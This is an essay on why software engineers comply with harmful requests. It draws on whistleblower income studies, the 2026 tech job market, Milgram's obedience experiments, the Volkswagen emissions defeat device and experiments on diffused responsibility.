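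The researchers then matched 86 of these whistleblowers with colleagues of similar age and position at the same firms. Whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower than they would otherwise have been, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year, and the gap was still there ten years after the lawsuit. But the researchers couldn't see anyone's actual pay, so they used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. This is a crude substitute, because someone can take a large pay cut without moving house. The researchers found no increase in bankruptcy or divorce.

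The average whistleblower had been earning about $75,600 a year, so 1.1 years without work costs about $83,000. Earning $6,500 less a year for ten years adds $65,000, for a rough total of $148,000, or nearly two years' pay. The junior engineer's missed pay in the table was based on nine months out of work. If she were out of work for 1.4 years, like the rank-and-file whistleblowers, her total loss would be $278,000 rather than $200,000, and her expected cost would be $55,600.

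Whistleblowers under the False Claims Act may receive a reward. Dey and colleagues put its expected value at about $140,000, which would cover most of that loss. They multiply an 18.5% chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20% share for the whistleblower. On those numbers, fewer than one in five whistleblowers are paid, and they receive about $760,000 on average. Those who are paid wait an average of four years. An engineer who refuses to build a lawful but harmful feature has no such claim, so she bears the whole loss. Severance pay may reduce it, but employers often want a signed exit agreement in return.

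Rank makes a difference, but it isn't clear how much. The full study finds lower incomes among both rank-and-file staff and middle managers. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, the researchers' own short summary, says instead that middle managers don't appear to bear substantial costs. The networking-site sample included only six senior managers, too few to support conclusions about them. The two versions agree on rank-and-file staff, the group most engineers belong to.

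Some whistleblowers face further trouble when they apply for work. According to *Whistleblowers Need Not Apply*, a US law article, employers see many applicants who have blown the whistle as disloyal or suspicious. In Britain, employers can mostly reject them legally, as the whistleblowing charity Protect points out in *Job Applicants*. Yaël Eisenstat, Facebook's former head of election integrity, wrote a newspaper article in 2019 about political advertising on the platform. She says her career then stalled for years, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta & Twitter* (2025). Anyone considering her for a job could find that article. An engineer who quietly declines a ticket leaves no public trace, so refusing should usually do less long-term harm to their career, unless the engineer's old manager tells other employers.

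### Layoffs, AI coding and the next job

The insurance engineer who spoke to Widder and colleagues was confident about finding work. He recalled that even after the 2008 financial crash, every developer he knew who lost a job had a new one within a week or two. He thought this gave developers a special responsibility to be stubborn about ethics. The researchers ran their survey in 2022, at the peak of the hiring boom.

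The job market has since become much harder. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, reports that US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, compared with 239,000 at the 2022 peak, and that hiring has fallen every year since that peak. Engineering vacancies at technology companies grew by only 2.5% in the past year, after growing 15% in 2025 and 29% in 2024. There are still far more vacancies than at the start of 2024 but fewer hires, which Rachitsky takes to mean that companies are finding it harder to recruit great engineers. An engineer whom companies don't consider great could take a long time to find a job.

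Layoffs add to the pressure to comply. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 178,450 job cuts announced by US technology companies between January and November, 16% more than in the same months of 2025, although cuts across all industries fell by 41%. The figure counts announced cuts and includes sales and support staff as well as engineers. A company already dismissing hundreds of people can easily add an engineer who refused a request, and she may never find out why she was on the list. Layoffs may therefore make retaliation more likely, and they may also make it take longer to find another job.

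The job market has worsened most for young developers. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites payroll data from Stanford's AI Index showing that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew by 6% to 12%. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that US software listings have risen by 15%, with senior and AI-related roles leading the recovery. Experienced engineers may therefore have about as much bargaining power as they did a few years ago, while recent graduates clearly have less.

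Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to AI. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) warns that entry-level jobs exposed to AI had begun to weaken in early 2022, as interest rates rose and companies corrected for the pandemic boom, months before ChatGPT appeared. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found similar relative declines around earlier recessions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, argue that companies have blamed AI for layoffs that had other causes. No official data show how many programming jobs AI has replaced (International Business Times, *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?*, 2026).

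How jobs are disappearing may matter more than why to an engineer deciding whether to refuse. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes research by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that companies adopting AI shrank their junior workforce mainly by hiring fewer people, not by dismissing them. If that is the general pattern, AI has made the next job harder to find without making dismissal much more likely, so it increases the loss in the expression more than the probability. If the junior engineer in the table could have found work in three months in 2022 instead of nine, her expected cost would have been $28,000 then, compared with $40,000 now.

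Engineers' beliefs about the job market also affect what they do. Andrew Duca, who founded a tax software company, told IT Brew that people are more afraid than before that they couldn't get another job if they lost their current one. But when Krzywdzinski (2026) surveyed 1,731 developers in eleven countries for *What do software developers think about the automation of their work*, most were cautiously optimistic about their prospects. Those whose work was already highly automated were significantly more worried about their job security, so the fear may spread as more teams hand their coding to agents.

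AI researchers with scarce skills should be in a stronger position to refuse, though there is little direct evidence on how they use that position. In China, 虎嗅网's *程序员何处去？* ("Where can programmers go?", 2026) describes employers competing for top algorithm specialists while demand for less skilled ones shrinks. A top researcher could probably find another job in weeks, and her employer would hesitate to lose her. But she may also have far more to lose. If she has $1 million in unvested shares that a new employer won't replace, even a 2% chance of dismissal has an expected cost of $20,000. Duca told IT Brew that people earning seven figures will "turn your head to a lot of things". Few companies do the most advanced work, so a bad reputation could also follow her, much as it followed the aid worker.

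### What complying costs

An engineer who complies avoids these risks but takes on others. One is lasting shame, which Sourour still felt about his quiz 16 years after he wrote it. Another is personal liability if the work turns out to be criminal. Engprax mentions that FTX's former director of engineering pleaded guilty over his part in wrongdoing at the failed cryptocurrency exchange.

If the junior engineer in the table considers only her own interests, she should refuse if she would give up four months' pay to avoid building the feature. She might do that for software that picks targets for a weapon, but probably not for a tedious cancellation page. The senior engineer has to give up only 12 days' pay, so he can reasonably refuse over much smaller harms. If companies want to hear about those smaller harms, they will have to reduce how much pay junior staff stand to lose by objecting.

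The threat of dismissal also comes before the regret. A manager can threaten to fire an engineer on the spot, as the insurance engineer's did, while Sourour felt no regret until a colleague sent him the news report. An engineer deciding whether to comply is therefore likely to give more weight to the risk to her job than to regret she doesn't feel yet.

Refusing doesn't always prevent regret. One respondent in Widder and colleagues' study turned down a contract on ethical grounds, and the company hired someone else. He later thought he would have been in a better ethical position if he had taken the contract and done the job badly.

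## Duty and authority: why an instruction feels binding

An engineer with ample savings and a second job offer may still feel that she ought to build what her manager asks for. A sense of duty might explain this. Fear of losing her job can't, just as it can't explain why most of the Dutch students obeyed. She agreed to do a job and accepts a salary for it. If she drops a task a week before a release, a colleague will have to pick it up. She may also believe in what the company does, such as treating a disease or defending the country, and see one doubtful feature as a minor harm by comparison.

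She may also think the ethical decision belongs to somebody else. The client asked for the feature, a product manager approved it and the lawyers didn't object, so she sees her own duty as building it well. Gogoll and colleagues' four levels of decision lend this view some support, since they leave developers to decide little more than how to build a product. An engineer owes these duties mostly to people she deals with every day, and she will probably never meet the users her work might hurt.

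Psychologists use "obedience" narrowly. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* defines it as complying with a legitimate authority's demand despite perceiving the demand as immoral and feeling torn about it. Sourour wasn't obedient in this sense, because he felt no conflict when he coded the quiz. A sense of duty can help produce both kinds of compliance. It can outweigh an engineer's doubts, or it can keep her from having any by leading her to believe that doubting is someone else's job.

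### Whose decision developers think it is

Developers tend to place responsibility with the people above them, as Stack Overflow's 2018 survey showed. *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers about the ethics of their work, found that they had some authority to step in for ethical reasons but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they were already making.

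Suppose a ticket asks for a page reminding customers what they will lose by cancelling. The engineer chooses how large to make the "Keep my plan" button, which option is preselected, and whether the reminder returns after the customer closes it. Each choice looks like a design detail, but together they determine whether the page informs customers or pressures them to stay. An engineer who makes these choices without noticing their effect can sincerely say that she left the ethics to her manager. Forty interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that some developers have more discretion than they use.

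Approval from the company's lawyers can mislead an engineer in a similar way. Lawyers advise on whether the company is allowed to build a feature and what it risks by doing so. She may assume from their approval that someone has weighed the harm to users, when nobody has.

### Milgram's shock experiments

The best-known evidence on obedience comes from experiments that Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran between August 1961 and May 1962. W. W. Norton's *Obedience to Authority*, a textbook chapter, describes the procedure. Participants answered a newspaper advertisement for what seemed to be a study of learning. Each acted as a "teacher" and was told to give an electric shock to a "learner", a genial middle-aged man who was secretly working with the experimenter, whenever the learner got a word wrong. The shocks started at 15 volts and rose in 15-volt steps to 450. The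 participant felt a 45-volt shock beforehand, so he knew that the shocks hurt, but the learner never received any.

If the participant hesitated, the experimenter replied with scripted prompts, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice; you must go on." Many participants asked who was responsible for what happened, and the experimenter told them he was.

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled most of the results after checking them against his handwritten data sheets. Four versions have close parallels in an engineer's work.

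| Version | What happened | Went on to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The participant gave the shocks, with the experimenter present and the learner crying out next door | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Assistant | The participant read out the words while someone else gave the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Absent experimenter | The experimenter told the participant to carry on alone, left a phone number and went away | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
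| Two peers refuse | Two other "teachers", both working with the experimenter, defied him, and he urged the participant to continue | 4 of 40 (10%) |

Each version had only 40 participants, so the true rate for the baseline could be anywhere from about 47% to 77%, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gaps between the baseline and the other three versions. Milgram's often-quoted figure of 65% comes from another version, in which the learner didn't cry out. Most software engineers have a role more like the assistant's than like that of the person at the switch.

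Disobedience was common across the versions of the experiment. In 21 of them, 323 of 740 participants (43.6%) continued to the maximum shock. Funder, in *Contrary to Belief, Not Everyone Will Blindly Follow Orders*, gives a lower average of 37.5% for 18 versions, partly because he includes some in which nobody continued, such as one where the learner demanded the shocks and the experimenter wanted them stopped.

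Haslam and colleagues also tested which features of the experiments made a difference, and found that a definite instruction from the experimenter mattered most. When he let participants choose the strength of each shock, only 1 in 40 reached 450 volts. When two experimenters disagreed about whether to go on, 4 of 20 reached it. Prestige seems to have mattered much less, since 19 of 40 still went to the end after Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport, Connecticut. If companies work the same way, a plain instruction from a manager increases compliance more than an employer's prestige does, and an engineer whose bosses openly disagree will find it much easier to stop.

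Few participants obeyed calmly. According to W. W. Norton, nearly all pointed out the learner's suffering to the experimenter, and many said they wouldn't continue but then did. The psychologist Lee Ross called this "ineffective and indecisive disobedience". The workplace equivalent is an engineer who objects but keeps building, and a manager can tolerate those objections because the work still gets done. Funder describes one participant who did stop, replying "oh, I have a lot of choice" when told that he had no other choice.

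The experiments have serious weaknesses. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the scripted prompts, and many participants seem to have doubted what they were told about the experiment. *Manufacturing Pessimism* draws on historical research suggesting that Milgram refined his procedure to get high compliance. The 62.5% figure therefore reflects a carefully arranged situation and is no guide to how obedient people are in general.

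Still, later experiments have produced similar behaviour under gentler conditions. Jerry Burger stopped his just after 150 volts, when the learner demands to be let out. At that point, 70% of his participants were willing to continue, compared with 82% of Milgram's. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) used a similar short procedure in Poland, without the learner's final demand for release. Although they told participants at least three times that they could leave and keep their payment, 36 of the 40 in the standard version pressed all ten switches.

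### Orders or shared goals

Milgram thought that many participants had entered an "agentic state", in which a person carries out an authority's orders and no longer feels fully responsible for the result. The participants were distressed, so the common term "blind obedience" describes their behavior poorly. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* describes more recent experiments with real shocks that support Milgram's idea. Volunteers felt less responsible and less guilty when they gave shocks under orders than when they chose freely. Only 27 of about 800 disobeyed.

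Other psychologists argue for "engaged followership", the view that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter's scientific goals and wanted to help him reach them. *Shock Treatment* describes an early test in which observers read about different versions of Milgram's experiment and estimated how strongly each would lead them to identify with the experimenter or the learner. Obedience had been higher in the versions where they expected to identify more with the experimenter. But Milgram never measured identification, so the test relied on estimates made decades later.

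If engaged followership is right, people should do more harm for a cause they value more. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Engaged followership and toxic science*. They told participants in an online imitation of the experiment that they were advancing either neuroscience or social science, expecting neuroscience to seem more like proper science. The neuroscience group completed more trials in the first two studies, but the third didn't reproduce the effect.

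Grzyb and Dolinski think the evidence for engaged followership is very weak. They cite research in which people obeyed just as readily when they thought they were taking part in a commercial marketing test as when they thought they were serving science. They also defend the agentic state against one of Milgram's findings. When asked afterwards to divide responsibility, fully obedient participants gave the experimenter only slightly more than themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that participants may have seen things differently during the experiment. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test by asking participants.

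The two theories have different implications for a company with a strong mission. If Milgram was right, the danger comes from the chain of command, whatever the company's mission. Managers should make sure engineers feel responsible for what they build, and should never offer to take on that responsibility for them, as Milgram's experimenter did.

If people obey because they share a goal, the engineers most committed to a company's mission will be the most willing to build a harmful feature that seems to serve it, and they may not need an order. The same commitment could also lead them to refuse a feature that betrays the mission. *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* describes the BBC Prison Study, which randomly assigned men to be guards or prisoners. The prisoners came to identify with one another and successfully challenged the guards. An engineer who objects to a feature at such a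 company would probably do best to argue that it is bad for the mission.

The laboratory evidence for the second theory, engaged followership, is mixed at best. But Milgram's participants had known about the experimenter's cause for only a few minutes, whereas an engineer may have chosen her employer for its mission and worked there for years. The theory could therefore explain more in companies than in laboratories.

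Embarrassment may matter as much as duty or authority. Grzyb and Dolinski report an analysis that compared versions of Milgram's experiment in which stopping meant a direct clash with the experimenter with versions in which it didn't. An average of 55% of participants went to the end in the first group, compared with 11% in the second. An engineer may likewise find it easier to decline a task in writing than in person. But she may also spend weeks writing the code with no manager in the room, so fear of an awkward conversation can't be the only reason she continues.

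### Volkswagen's defeat device

Engineers at Volkswagen took part in a nine-year fraud, and several objected during it. The fullest official account is in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which includes a statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted as true when it pleaded guilty in 2017. The statement identifies those involved only by letters and job descriptions. Because Volkswagen's lawyers agreed to it as part of a settlement, it may be less damaging to the company than a trial would have been.

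In 2006, supervisors developing a Volkswagen diesel engine for the American market realised that they couldn't meet strict new limits on nitrogen oxides with a car that enough customers would want. Engineers working under them created software, known as a defeat device, that recognised the standard driving pattern of the official emissions test. The car kept within the limits during a test, but on the road it ran its pollution controls much less effectively and sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

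The engineers borrowed the idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. On 17 May 2006, one of them warned colleagues by email that Audi's software was pure "cycle-beating", meaning that it existed to defeat the test, and could "absolutely not be used" in its current form for the American project. That autumn, lower-level engineers objected to the device with their supervisors' support and took the matter to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. They escalated early, as the IEEE committee advised. At a meeting in about November, employees explained what the software was for. The head of engine development decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught.

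Members of the team responsible for meeting US emissions standards still disagreed openly at a meeting on 5 October 2007, and a new head of engine development let the project proceed.

In 2012, parts began to fail in cars on American roads. Engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode during normal driving, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They explained this to two senior supervisors in separate meetings, using a document to show how the software worked. Each supervisor told them to destroy the document.

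The engineers then improved the device. They made the cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software detected a test. They also had the software check the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns in a laboratory. Some employees were uneasy about the steering-wheel check and asked for a decision from higher up. The supervisor in charge of engine development approved it around April 2013.

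Both theories of obedience fit parts of this story. The employees who asked for a decision resemble Milgram's participants, who wanted to know who was responsible and carried on once they had an answer. But thinking of the steering wheel took ingenuity, which people who have merely surrendered to authority don't usually offer. Whoever thought of it may have wanted the American project to succeed, or just enjoyed solving a hard problem. The fraud also grew in steps, as Milgram's shocks did. An engineer who had accepted software that recognised a test in 2007 would have struggled to explain why recognising it more accurately was wrong in 2013.

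There is little direct evidence of what the engineers felt. The statement contains nothing about why those who objected went back to work, whether anyone refused, or whether anyone suffered for speaking up. Those who went back may have done so from a sense of duty or because they feared for their jobs.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University found that two of the cars emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount on the road. Regulators asked increasingly specific questions, and supervisors decided to hide the device while appearing to cooperate. On about 18 August 2015, they approved a script for a meeting with California's regulator. The next day, an employee disobeyed them and told the regulator that some cars treated their emissions differently during tests. By then, regulators were threatening not to approve the next year's models, so the truth might have come out soon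 anyway. Still, this disclosure led to Volkswagen's admission about two weeks later, after nine years of internal objections had failed to stop the device.

Deferring to the lawyers didn't protect anyone either. Before Volkswagen admitted to the device, an in-house lawyer told engineers that they would soon have to preserve their documents and should "check" them first. Several took this as advice to delete them. About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees destroyed thousands of files to protect the company and themselves. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice and conspiracy.

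### Who paid for it

Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine in the United States. By the time of the plea agreement, it had dismissed six people over the fraud, suspended eight and disciplined three more.

James Liang, one of the engineers who went to prison, had worked for Volkswagen since 1983 and moved to the United States in 2008. Prosecutors said that he helped calibrate the cars to pass the tests and later helped mislead regulators. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and the judge sentenced him to 40 months and fined him $200,000, according to The Wall Street Journal's *VW Engineer Is Sentenced* (2017). Prosecutors had asked for 36 months and $20,000. The court had already taken his cooperation into account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*.

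Liang's lawyer told the court that Liang had "blindly executed a crime because of a misguided loyalty to his employer". A lawyer asking for mercy has good reason to say this, but Liang's 34 years at the company make it believable. The judge was not persuaded and called Liang an important member of a long conspiracy. CGTN's *VW engineer sentenced to 40-month prison term in diesel case* reports that the judge hoped the sentence would deter other engineers and executives in the car industry.

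An engineer can be guilty of conspiracy without coming up with the fraud or profiting from it. The U.S. Department of Justice says that prosecutors charging someone with conspiring to defraud the United States must prove that two or more people agreed to defraud it by dishonest means, that the defendant knowingly and voluntarily joined them, and that at least one member did something to advance the plan. An engineer who understands what her code is for and builds it as part of such a plan could meet these conditions, even if the plan was her manager's idea. No such charge applies to a feature that is harmful but lawful.

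Liang went to prison first, but not because of his rank. He lived in the United States, where the authorities could reach him. American prosecutors also charged several more senior people, including the man who led the team behind the first engine with the device, the trade publication Automotive Fleet reported. Most of them were in Germany, and The Wall Street Journal thought their extradition unlikely.

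German courts have taken much longer. In 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud, sentencing two to prison and giving two suspended sentences, but the verdict isn't final because of appeals. idowa's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* (2026) reports that the last of the large trials opened on 24 November 2026, against six former executives and employees. Prosecutors accuse them, among other things, of knowing about the device and failing in their duty to stop the company from making and selling the cars. The defendants are presumed innocent, and hearings are scheduled until December 2028. If the court accepts the prosecutors' argument, some employees had a legal duty to intervene, which would override any duty they felt to keep quiet.

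### When it is reasonable to defer

An engineer who objects may be wrong. She sees a ticket for a login tracker, while her manager may have seen the legal advice, the user research and the break-in that prompted the request. Similarly, some of Milgram's obedient participants trusted Yale not to let an experimenter kill a man, and they were right, because the learner was unharmed.

Mistakes also add up when many people can each stop a project. Suppose 20 engineers work on a harmless feature, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is harmful. If any one of them could block it, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that somebody would do so would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Colleagues talk to each other and tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual figure would be lower, but the problem is real. This is a good argument against secretly sabotaging a feature but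 a much weaker one against refusing openly, because the manager can listen to the refusal, disagree and give the work to someone else.

Some instructions also carry out a legitimate public decision. If an elected government openly decides to buy a missile defence system, an engineer who sabotages the software puts her own judgement above that of the voters. If she only declines to work on it, she leaves their decision in place. Respect for democracy therefore limits how she may object, but it doesn't oblige her to write the code.

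At Volkswagen, these were all reasons not to defer. The engineers understood the software well enough to explain it to their supervisors, and the one who called it cycle-beating was right. The emissions limit was the public decision, so anyone who deferred to the supervisors helped override it. The engineers had also given the head of engine development a chance to correct them, but he effectively conceded that they were right by telling them "don't get caught."

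An engineer can often find out whether deference makes sense by asking her manager what he knows that she doesn't. A good answer may change her mind. If the answer is confidential, as it may be in security work, she can ask whether someone who doesn't depend on the project has checked it. She should be more careful when the person who knows most also gains most from her compliance. Sourour's client presumably knew the drug's side effects far better than he did, but it also wanted to sell the drug, so its knowledge was a poor reason to trust its rule.

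## Diffused responsibility: how dividing the work hides who decided

Sourour could see what his quiz did because he wrote all of it. On a larger product, an engineer may write one part of a harmful feature without seeing the whole, so she doesn't know there is anything to object to. Even if she works out what the parts do together, she may think the harm is somebody else's concern, or that her refusal wouldn't prevent it.

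### A tracker in four tickets

Suppose a retailer decides to sell records of its customers' movements to an advertising broker without telling them. Nobody has to write a ticket asking for covert surveillance. The work could reach four engineers as four separate tickets:

1. Ask for access to the phone's location, so that the app can show the nearest shop.
2. Keep the location up to date while the app is closed, so that the map loads faster.
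3. Copy the app's database to a partner's server every night.
4. Shorten the privacy notice so that it fits on small screens.

Each ticket looks harmless on its own. A colleague who reviews the nightly copy would check that it copies everything and recovers from failures. She couldn't tell from the code that the partner is a broker, or that another engineer has just cut the sentence about data sharing from the privacy notice. The tracker could pass four careful reviews without any reviewer looking at it as a whole. The engineers might not even write the code that collects the locations if they add a ready-made mapping library that does it.

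Programmers have to divide work like this to build a large app, because no one can keep all of its code in her head. Since the 1970s, they have built large systems out of modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. An engineer who adds a payment module needs to know only what to send it and what comes back. But modules also make it easy for an engineer not to know what other people do with her code.

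Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, wrote in the 1990s about the problem of many hands, in which responsibility for an outcome becomes hard to locate because many people contributed to it. According to *Survey of Trustworthy AI* (2023), she counted it among four barriers to accountability in computing. The others were accepting bugs as normal, blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it. The problem of many hands mainly affects people who try to assign responsibility afterward, such as a judge who wants to know who decided to sell the customers' records, whereas diffused responsibility affects the engineers while they are still working. Perfect records of who did what would help the judge, but the engineers might still feel that their own small parts hardly mattered.

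Sometimes nobody could have foreseen the harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that a risk can arise from the way different suppliers' technologies interact, and may not show until someone uses the finished system. With the retailer's tracker, someone could have foreseen the harm, because whoever divided up the work knew what the tracker was for.

### Passing the question along the supply chain

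AI engineers often build on models and tools from other organisations, and pass their own work on to people they never meet. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) reported on interviews with 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. They readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but thought dealing with it was someone else's job, almost always someone outside their own team.

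Those who made general-purpose tools held their users responsible. One compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment. If a buyer used it to make gun barrels, he didn't know how he could stop the harm, "because I didn't make the gun." An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation didn't take full responsibility for the framework he used, since it came from an open-source project, and he thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the translations. He expected any engineer who reused his work to know about bias already.

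Engineers closer to the customer could see more of the possible harm, but colleagues shielded some of them from it. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients called its programme managers a "buffer" between engineers and users. This let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects", and he wanted less contact with customers.

Some employers had made no one responsible for ethics, or had made it a minor part of someone's job. One engineer had no time in his week to think about responsible AI, and no manager had told him to. Other teams gave the ethics paperwork to contractors. At one company, executives cancelled two large contracts on ethical grounds, and an engineer whose team had held them found out from an announcement. He agreed with the decision but would have liked to take part in it. He learned from the announcement that his company had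 limits, but not how to raise a concern about the next contract.

The engineers cared when they saw the people their work would affect. A client asked one woman's team for what it called "object tracking". She watched the videos the client had supplied for training the software and saw garment workers who started at six in the morning and finished at nine at night. She realised that the software would report a worker taking a break as doing nothing. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only one who looked at the footage. A colleague who had read only the client's description would have had no reason to object.

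Twenty-seven interviews can't show how common these attitudes are. Some of the engineers were also partly right, since the makers of a general tool can't control what strangers do with it. But they can often make harm more difficult. One team removed parts of its tools that would have made it too easy to turn face-detection software into software that identifies people. A determined person could still do this, but it would take more work.

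Widder's later summary, *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* (2023), argues that engineers disavow responsibility because the supply chain breaks up the knowledge they would need to feel responsible. If he is right, employers could change a good deal just by writing on each ticket who will use the result and for what. The garment case supports his argument, but the defence lead gives reason to doubt it, because he knew who his customers were and preferred not to hear more.

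### Eight people and eight mice

An engineer who knows and cares about a feature's harm may still build it because she thinks refusing would change nothing. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) tested how much this reasoning affects behaviour when the harm is real.

They recruited 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, and showed them a video of mice being gassed. Of these, 124 each decided alone whether to take €10 and have a healthy young mouse killed, or take nothing and let it live for about two years. The other 128 were in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Each member made the same choice privately and kept any money they took, but if even one member took the €10, all eight mice died. Participants learned afterwards that the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have been killed if not for the experiment.

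Of those who decided alone, 46.0% agreed to the killing. In the groups, 58.6% did. Every group lost all its mice.

A member of such a group can save the mice only if the other seven also refuse. Call the chance that each of them agrees to the killing *q*, so that each refuses with probability 1 − *q*. If they decide independently, the chance that all seven refuse is 1 − *q* multiplied by itself seven times:

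*chance that one refusal saves the mice = (1 − q)⁷*

If *q* is 0.4, this is 0.6⁷, or just under 3%. If *q* is 0.1, it is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If *q* is 58.6%, the rate Falk and colleagues observed, it is about 0.2%.

Refusing costs €10 whether or not it saves the mice. Someone who cares only about outcomes should refuse if saving them is worth more to her than €10 divided by the chance that her refusal will save them. This threshold is about €21 when *q* is 0.1 and about €357 when *q* is 0.4. Each person who takes the money also makes the others' refusals less likely to save the mice, which gives them a reason to take it too.

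The participants seem to have reasoned roughly like this, since those who thought they were less likely to be pivotal were more likely to take the money. They could have adopted that belief afterwards as an excuse, so in a second experiment the researchers asked 87 uninvolved people to predict how likely a group member was to be pivotal. Their average prediction was close to that of the people making the choice, which is some evidence that the belief was not an excuse. Group members in the mouse experiment greatly overestimated their influence, and about half put their chance of being pivotal above 10%. More accurate beliefs might have led even more of them to take the money. But not everyone made the calculation, since 17.9% of those who were certain that they were not pivotal still refused.

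With samples this size, the true difference between groups and individuals could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 25 percentage points. The second experiment makes the result more convincing. Participants chose between €10 for themselves and a donation to a charity for children with cancer. When deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% in groups where one selfish choice destroyed the whole donation. When the groups chose again, after learning their donations were lost, the share rose to about 71%. In another version, group members chose in turn, knowing what earlier members had done. Of the 153 who knew the donation was already gone, only eight turned down the money.

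The rule caused more of the additional deaths than the change in behaviour did. Even if the group members had been as willing to refuse as the people who decided alone, all eight would have refused only 0.7% of the time (0.54⁸), so nearly all the mice would still have died.

### When every engineer can stop the work

Some software tasks follow the rule that applied to the mice. If any one of eight colleagues may approve a change, someone who writes a harmful change needs only one of them to agree. But many features need several people who each do something different. The retailer's tracker needs all four of its tickets. Without the nightly copy, nothing reaches the broker, and with the original privacy notice, the tracking is no longer secret. Any of the four engineers can stop the tracker, at least until a manager reassigns her ticket.

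A few objectors can achieve far more when a feature needs everyone's work than when any one person can build it. Suppose eight people each have an independent 10% chance of refusing. If the feature needs all eight, the chance that at least one refuses and stops it is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. If any one of them is enough, it is stopped only if all eight refuse, and the chance of that is 0.1⁸, or one in a hundred million. An engineer whose part is essential may still not be pivotal, because a colleague may have already refused, but then the harm has already been prevented. In the mouse experiment, participants who gave up the money but weren't pivotal failed to save the mice.

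| Task | Who has to agree | What one refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a change that any of eight colleagues may approve | One of the eight | The author asks another colleague |
| Exporting customers' data that eight employees can reach | One of the eight | Someone else runs the export |
| Releasing a product that needs sign-off from legal, security and product staff | All three | The release waits, unless an executive overrules the refusal |
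| Building a tracker from parts by four specialists | All four | The tracker waits until someone else can do the missing part |

A feature can move from one structure to the other. A specialist's code is essential only while no one else at the company can write it, and a sign-off is essential only if executives respect it.

People who can stop something may not feel responsible for it. Behnk, Hao and Reuben (2017), in *Partners in Crime*, studied this with students in Spain. One student, the sender, told another, the receiver, which of ten options to choose. One option paid each of them €10, while another paid the receiver only €3 and the sender more than €10. In one version of the game, the sender could lie and tell the receiver that the €3 option paid €10. The researchers measured how much extra money a sender wanted before telling the lie.

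Senders who decided alone wanted €3.43 on average. When two senders had to agree, so that either could block the lie, they wanted only €2.10 each. The two couldn't talk, so neither had persuaded the other. The game was also played in a version where the harmful message was true. Across both versions, senders who shared the decision thought the harmful message more acceptable, and those who sent it reported less guilt (2.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 for lone senders). But when a second person shared the money and had no say, the sender wanted €3.95, about as much as a lone sender. People seem to feel less responsible when somebody else shares the decision, and not merely the money.

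The comparison of lies involved only 20 to 36 decision-makers in each arrangement, and the stakes were a few euros, far less than a career. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that telling engineers they are pivotal would solve the problem. Each of the paired senders could have stopped the lie alone, and as Behnk and colleagues point out, theories based on being pivotal don't clearly predict that they would behave worse. The result also fits Milgram's finding that participants went on most often when someone else gave the shocks.

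Diffused responsibility also means that adding more approvals, the usual remedy, may not help. Suppose a lone reviewer would reject 30% of harmful features. If sharing the decision lowered each reviewer's rate to 20%, two reviewers deciding independently would stop 36% between them. If it lowered each rate to 15%, they would stop only about 28%, less than the lone reviewer. Nobody has measured these rates for engineers, so it isn't clear whether a second approval helps or hurts.

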